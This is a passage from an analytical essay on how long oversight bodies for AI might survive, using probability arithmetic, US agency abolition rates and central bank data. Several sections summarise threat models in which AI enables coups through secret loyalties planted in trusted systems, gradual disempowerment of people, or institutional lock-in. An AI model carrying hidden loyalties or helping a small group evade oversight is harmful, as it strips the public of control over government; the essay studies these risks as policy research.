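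A change that outsiders impose on many bodies at once would be more informative still. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Slaughter* ended removal protection at many agencies on the same day, whatever their quality or political support. Researchers could compare the agencies' decisions before and after the ruling, but they would need to start before 2025, because Trump's dismissals that year had already given the remaining commissioners reason to fear removal.

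### Backup bodies

If no single design is reliable, a founder can create more than one body. When each of n bodies has a chance p of lasting, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one lasts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If two bodies each have a 50% chance of lasting and fail independently, the chance that at least one lasts is 75%. If they always fail together, the chance stays at 50%. Most real cases lie between these extremes. The middle column below assumes that half of each body's yearly risk comes from a shared cause that would end all of them.

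| Number of bodies | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 65% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 69% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 71% | 50% |

If half the risk is shared, adding bodies cannot raise the chance above 71%, which is the chance that the shared cause never occurs. After the second or third body, a founder gains more by reducing what the bodies share, such as a budget, an appointing official or a legal precedent, than by adding another. For international organizations, *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death, and many of these organizations ended during the Great Depression. Debre and Dijkstra found no clear effect of falling national income or of conflict between members, so researchers still disagree about how large the shared risk is.

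The formula also assumes that either body could do the whole job. When one body inspects and another punishes, the system needs both. If each body independently has a 50% chance of working, the system has only a 25% chance, so splitting a task between bodies can make oversight more fragile.

### Repair

A body that fails can sometimes recover. If it works for an average of W years before failing and takes an average of R years to repair, its long-run share of time in working order is

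W / (W + R).

An oversight body that works for 20 years on average and takes 5 to repair is sound 80% of the time. Doubling its working life to 40 years or halving its repair time raises this to 89%. If two bodies that are each sound 80% of the time failed and recovered independently, the public would be without a sound overseer only 4% of the time.

The repair time includes the years before anyone notices the failure. For the US intelligence failures that led to new laws, the median repair time was about seven years. With that repair time, the body in the example would be sound 74% of the time.

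Over 50 years, the body that is sound 80% of the time in the long run would spend about 10 years in a failed state. At a constant failure rate, it would have only an 8% chance of never failing in that time. Repair is therefore a good substitute for durability when the harm from a lapse builds up slowly, but not when a short lapse could do permanent damage.

When an institution ends, its successors can repair some of the damage. Dijkstra and colleagues (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 major international organizations that had ended and found that legal arrangements or assets carried over to other institutions in 21 cases. The International Refugee Organization, for example, shaped the design of the UN's present refugee agency. By contrast, of the 74 US independent agencies that ended, Boin and colleagues list only eight that merged or that another body replaced or absorbed.

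Suppose protection from dismissal halves the yearly rate of capture from 5% to 2.5%, but also halves the rate of recovery from 20% to 10%. By the same arithmetic, the body is sound 80% of the time in the long run, with or without protection. Over the first two decades, protection raises the share of sound years from 84% to 87% if the body starts out sound, but lowers it from 64% to 51% if the body starts out captured. Publication duties and outside enforcers may help more, because they can speed up recovery without making capture easier. If they doubled the recovery rate from 20% to 40% and left the capture rate at 5%, the body would be sound 89% of the time in the long run.

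## How far the historical rates apply to AI oversight

Suppose Congress creates an AI regulator in 2027. The table applies three yearly rates from the historical record to that regulator, assuming each rate stays constant.

| Rate per year | Event counted | Source | Chance of none by 2047 | Chance of none by 2077 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Abolition of an agency that already existed in 1923 | Kaufman | 94% | 86% |
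| 3.9% | Abolition of an agency created since 1946, including some reorganizations | Lewis | 46% | 14% |
| 7% | Replacement of a central bank governor for political reasons | Bolhuis and colleagues | 25% | 3% |

Kaufman's rate is a poor fit for a new regulator because it comes from agencies that had already proved durable by 1923. Lewis's 3.9% rate comes from new agencies, but presidents and departments created most of them without a statute. Agencies created by statute had about half the risk of the others, which implies a rate of roughly 2.5% a year for them. At that rate, the regulator would have a 61% chance of surviving to 2047 and a 29% chance of surviving to 2077.

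Even the benefit of a statute is uncertain. Lewis's model assumes that every agency still open in 1997 will eventually close. When Lewis tested this assumption by adding up to 100 years to those agencies' lifespans, the estimated effects of fixed features such as a statute shrank but remained statistically significant.

Assuming a constant rate also gets the timing of the risk wrong. In the main estimate in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, the risk of abolition peaks at age five, which would be 2032. Other estimates put the peak as late as 2039. The United States will elect a president in 2028 and 2032. Lewis estimated that when unified control passes from the party that created an agency to the other party, the agency is about 20% less likely to survive ten years.

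The 7% rate is harder to apply. After the *Slaughter* ruling, a president could probably dismiss the head of the regulator at will, so a new president would usually choose a new head. Bolhuis and colleagues would probably code many of these changes as political, although most would be ordinary results of an election. That could mean one political change every four to eight years, or roughly 12% to 25% a year.

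A narrower count comes closer to measuring a loss of independence. Of the 50 political changes, 18 brought in a governor with unorthodox views, a rate of 2.6% a year. At that rate, a central bank would have about a 60% chance of going 20 years without such an appointment. Neither count includes pressure on governors who stay in office.

None of these figures forecasts integrity. A regulator keeps its integrity only if it avoids abolition, legal weakening, dormancy and capture. To use an invented capture rate as an example, if abolition and capture each had a 2.5% annual risk, a regulator would have a 37% chance of avoiding both until 2047 and an 8% chance until 2077.

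### Why AI oversight could fail sooner

Many of the older regulators oversaw industries that changed slowly. As an invented example, suppose each major change in an industry's technology has a 20% chance of making its regulator useless. The regulator would have a 64% chance of still being useful after 20 years if such changes came every ten years, but only an 11% chance if they came every two years. If obsolescence works this way, failure rates from slower industries are much too low for AI.

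*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. It also says AI development may outpace regulators. A regulator could use AI to keep up, but the paper warns that reviewing AI decisions may then depend on still more AI. If inspectors relied on models from the companies they inspect, a flaw in those models could hide the same problem from both the inspectors and the companies.

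The companies are few and very rich, so they can organize politically more easily than an industry with thousands of members. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which companies use their wealth to influence policy, and favorable policy makes them wealthier. If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and the government would depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich states already do. The whole government would then have the conflict of interest that the Minerals Management Service had over drilling, and splitting one agency would not remove it.

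Few people can test advanced models, and AI companies compete with the regulator to hire them. Bank examiners were more lenient in states with less experienced staff. An AI regulator that lost its best evaluators could therefore become more lenient even if its budget and legal powers stayed the same.

National rivalry gives governments a reason to weaken their own regulators. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, writes that the US administration sees the AI industry as critical to American leadership and military dominance, and that China funds AI research partly for military purposes. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defense or regulation to lose ground to those that give AI more power. Lewis found that agencies faced a higher risk of abolition in wartime, but this supports the argument only loosely, because the agencies that presidents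 closed had not necessarily hindered the war effort.

AI could also help a small group take power. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of these people. It warns about AI systems built to be loyal to a leader, secret loyalties planted in systems that others trust, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable models.

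A group that seized power in an AI-enabled coup could disable every oversight body in the country at once, so backup bodies would offer little protection. Historically, a coup roughly doubled the risk that a constitution would end. That figure is a poor guide to the danger of an AI-enabled coup, because the leaders of past coups still needed people to help them govern. No historical rate gives the yearly probability of an AI-enabled coup.

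Oversight could also fail without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues describe a government in which AI systems carry out most policy, while oversight boards remain but struggle to control those systems. Elections and protests continue but have less effect, because the government no longer needs much cooperation from the public.

Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who see that they are losing influence may organize against it, and such conflicts have often changed how societies used a technology. This criticism is only partly fair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss boycotts, strikes, votes and protests, and argue that AI would weaken each of them. Four of the five failures in the record of intelligence oversight led to new laws, which gives Jedlička some support. But each law came after the failure became public, and a gradual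 loss of control might never produce a scandal.

Jedlička also argues that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity". Such an upheaval could strengthen a young regulator or destroy it, so the projections are less certain in both directions.

### Why it could last longer

Regulators have lasted longer than most other agencies. Lewis later estimated that they had a 48% chance of surviving 50 years. If the risk of being abolished is constant, that works out to about 1.5% a year and a 74% chance of surviving to 2047.

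AI could also make an overseer less dependent on the companies it checks than the Federal Aviation Administration has been on aircraft manufacturers. A regulator of AI companies could use AI to read every test log and safety report, if the law gave it access to them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work that people can, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. They claim only that this would be feasible, not that it is likely or good.

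Holden Karnofsky had earlier suggested that advanced AI could make whole societies stable for billions of years, but he listed the idea among the weakest points of his essay series on AI. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and links to informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* develops the argument in much more detail.

### Testing the lock-in argument

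The argument begins with the preservation of information. Suppose an institution stores its goals in three digital copies, and each has an independent chance p of corruption in a given year. If a majority vote repairs the copies every year, the yearly chance that the vote gives the wrong answer is

3p² − 2p³.

When p is 1%, this is about 0.03%. A single copy would have about a 60% chance of staying intact for 50 years, and three copies would have a 98.5% chance. With more copies, the risk becomes negligible.

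This is the most secure part of the argument, but the institutions in the historical record rarely failed because someone lost the text of their rules. The Federal Trade Commission's statute still contained its 1914 protection against dismissal when the Supreme Court made it unenforceable.

Institutions more often change because people reinterpret their goals, or because leaders die and their successors want something else. AI systems do not have to age or choose successors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could keep copies of AI systems that understood its original goals and use them to check later decisions. But developers would first have to give those systems the right goals. Every copy would share any mistake the developers made, so a majority vote among the copies would confirm it.

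With AI workers, the institution would also no longer depend on people who might strike, leak or rebel. Kulveit and colleagues fear this change, because officials and soldiers who can refuse orders have limited what bad governments could do. Disobedience, such as Edward Snowden's leak, has also helped to repair oversight. An institution whose staff never disobeyed would be more stable, but outsiders would be less likely to learn that it had gone wrong.

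The institution must also survive attacks from outside. In the scenario that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and give it the means to defend itself. An AI regulator's position is very different. A regulator that no government or company could defeat would be the most powerful actor, and someone else would have to oversee it. A government could close a weaker regulator, however loyal its AI systems were.

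The regulator would also have to last until this technology existed. If that took until 2037, a regulator founded in 2027 would have a 68% chance of surviving until then at Lewis's rate of 3.9% a year. Lock-in would then preserve whatever the regulator had become, even if companies had captured it. The argument gives good reason to think that AI could make some governments or companies very hard to remove, but much weaker reason to think that it would make their overseers last.

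A modest use of AI inspectors might still help. Two rival countries could assign treaty inspections to AI systems that both had examined, so that neither could quietly change the inspectors' instructions, though either could leave the treaty.

### Should an oversight body last?

A durable body can also preserve its founders' mistakes. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation may bind the next. He calculated from the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables that half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and he therefore proposed a 19-year limit for laws and constitutions.

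Jefferson's expiry period for laws matters little for AI because it depends only on how long adults live, not on how quickly a technology changes. It would also be longer today. His reason for not relying on repeal is more useful. He argued that unequal representation, factions, bribery and the many checks on legislation often prevent people from repealing a bad law. The Interstate Commerce Commission's protection of truckers, which lasted 45 years, is an example of this problem.

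In a passage that Lewis quotes, Kaufman warned that if agencies never died, "a population of immortals would gradually attain immense proportions". Lewis's termination rate suggests that this is not happening to US agencies in general, but AI oversight bodies could accumulate this way if founders made each new one very hard to close.

*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written in February 1790, replied that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Each deadline could also create new factions, and the country might be left without a government if the factions failed to agree. The obstacles that Jefferson said blocked repeal would also block renewal. The US privacy board had a gap of this kind when it went 55 months without members.

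Madison also thought that later generations could owe something to earlier ones, as when a debt taken on to repel an invasion benefits people not yet born. Limits that prevented an irreversible AI disaster would fit this argument well, because later voters could repeal an unnecessary limit but could not undo the disaster.

Madison held that people consent to a law if they do not object to it. This is unconvincing when a minority can block repeal, as Jefferson had already pointed out. Jefferson's case for making laws expire is stronger for detailed rules, such as a limit on computation that new methods may soon make pointless. For the body that enforces the rules, Madison's case against expiry is stronger, because a gap in enforcement could do lasting harm. A legislature could therefore set expiry dates for the rules but not for the body.

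### One body, several bodies, or scheduled renewal

Plans such as MIRI's treaty and *A Narrow Path* rely mainly on one lasting international system. A single permanent body can collect expertise and apply one set of rules, but it has to survive every threat by itself. It needs secure funding, access to the companies, and a way to update its methods with its founders' approval. To have a 90% chance of keeping its integrity for 50 years, its yearly risk of failure must be no more than about 0.2%. Kaufman's rate for abolition alone is higher than that.

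Detailed protections for a body meant to be permanent help only while it exists. Lewis notes that much of the research on insulating agencies from politics assumes that their structure will last. Lewis suggests that if politicians can easily abolish agencies, precise statutes, required procedures and budget rules may protect a policy better than agency structure does. A founder could write inspection duties into law separately from the agency, so that a successor agency would inherit them.

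Several overlapping bodies could keep oversight going when one fails, but only if their failures have different causes. They would need separate budgets, appointing officials and legal foundations, and each would need enough access and power to do the essential work alone. *Slaughter* is the clearest warning that one legal change could weaken several bodies at once. Bodies that used the same AI model to inspect companies could also all miss the same danger.

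Kulveit and colleagues doubt that separate institutions will necessarily correct one another, because a company can use its wealth to influence the government, the press and public opinion at once. They also warn that using one sound institution to control another can leave the sound one more exposed to pressure. For example, if a state attorney general became the only official willing to challenge AI companies, the companies would have reason to concentrate their lobbying and campaign money on that office.

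Scheduled renewal would give each generation of legislators a chance to correct or replace a regulator. It needs a legislature that can act on time and reviewers with sources of information outside the regulator and the industry. In Lewis's main models, the yearly risk of abolition for temporary agencies was about 3.7 times that for other agencies. Some temporary agencies, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, had a limited task to finish, so the figure probably overstates the risk for a regulator with continuing work.

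Much depends on what happens when the legislature can't agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at each review Congress has a 60% chance of voting to keep the regulator, a 10% chance of voting to close it, and a 30% chance of deadlocking.

| Rule | Survives one review | Survives three reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator closes unless Congress votes to keep it | 60% | 22% |
| The regulator continues unless Congress votes to close it | 90% | 73% |

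With reviews every five years, the regulator would face three before its twentieth year. If it closes unless Congress renews it, three-quarters of the closures at each review result from deadlock rather than a decision to close it. If it continues unless Congress closes it, deadlock does not harm a sound regulator, but it also lets a captured one survive.
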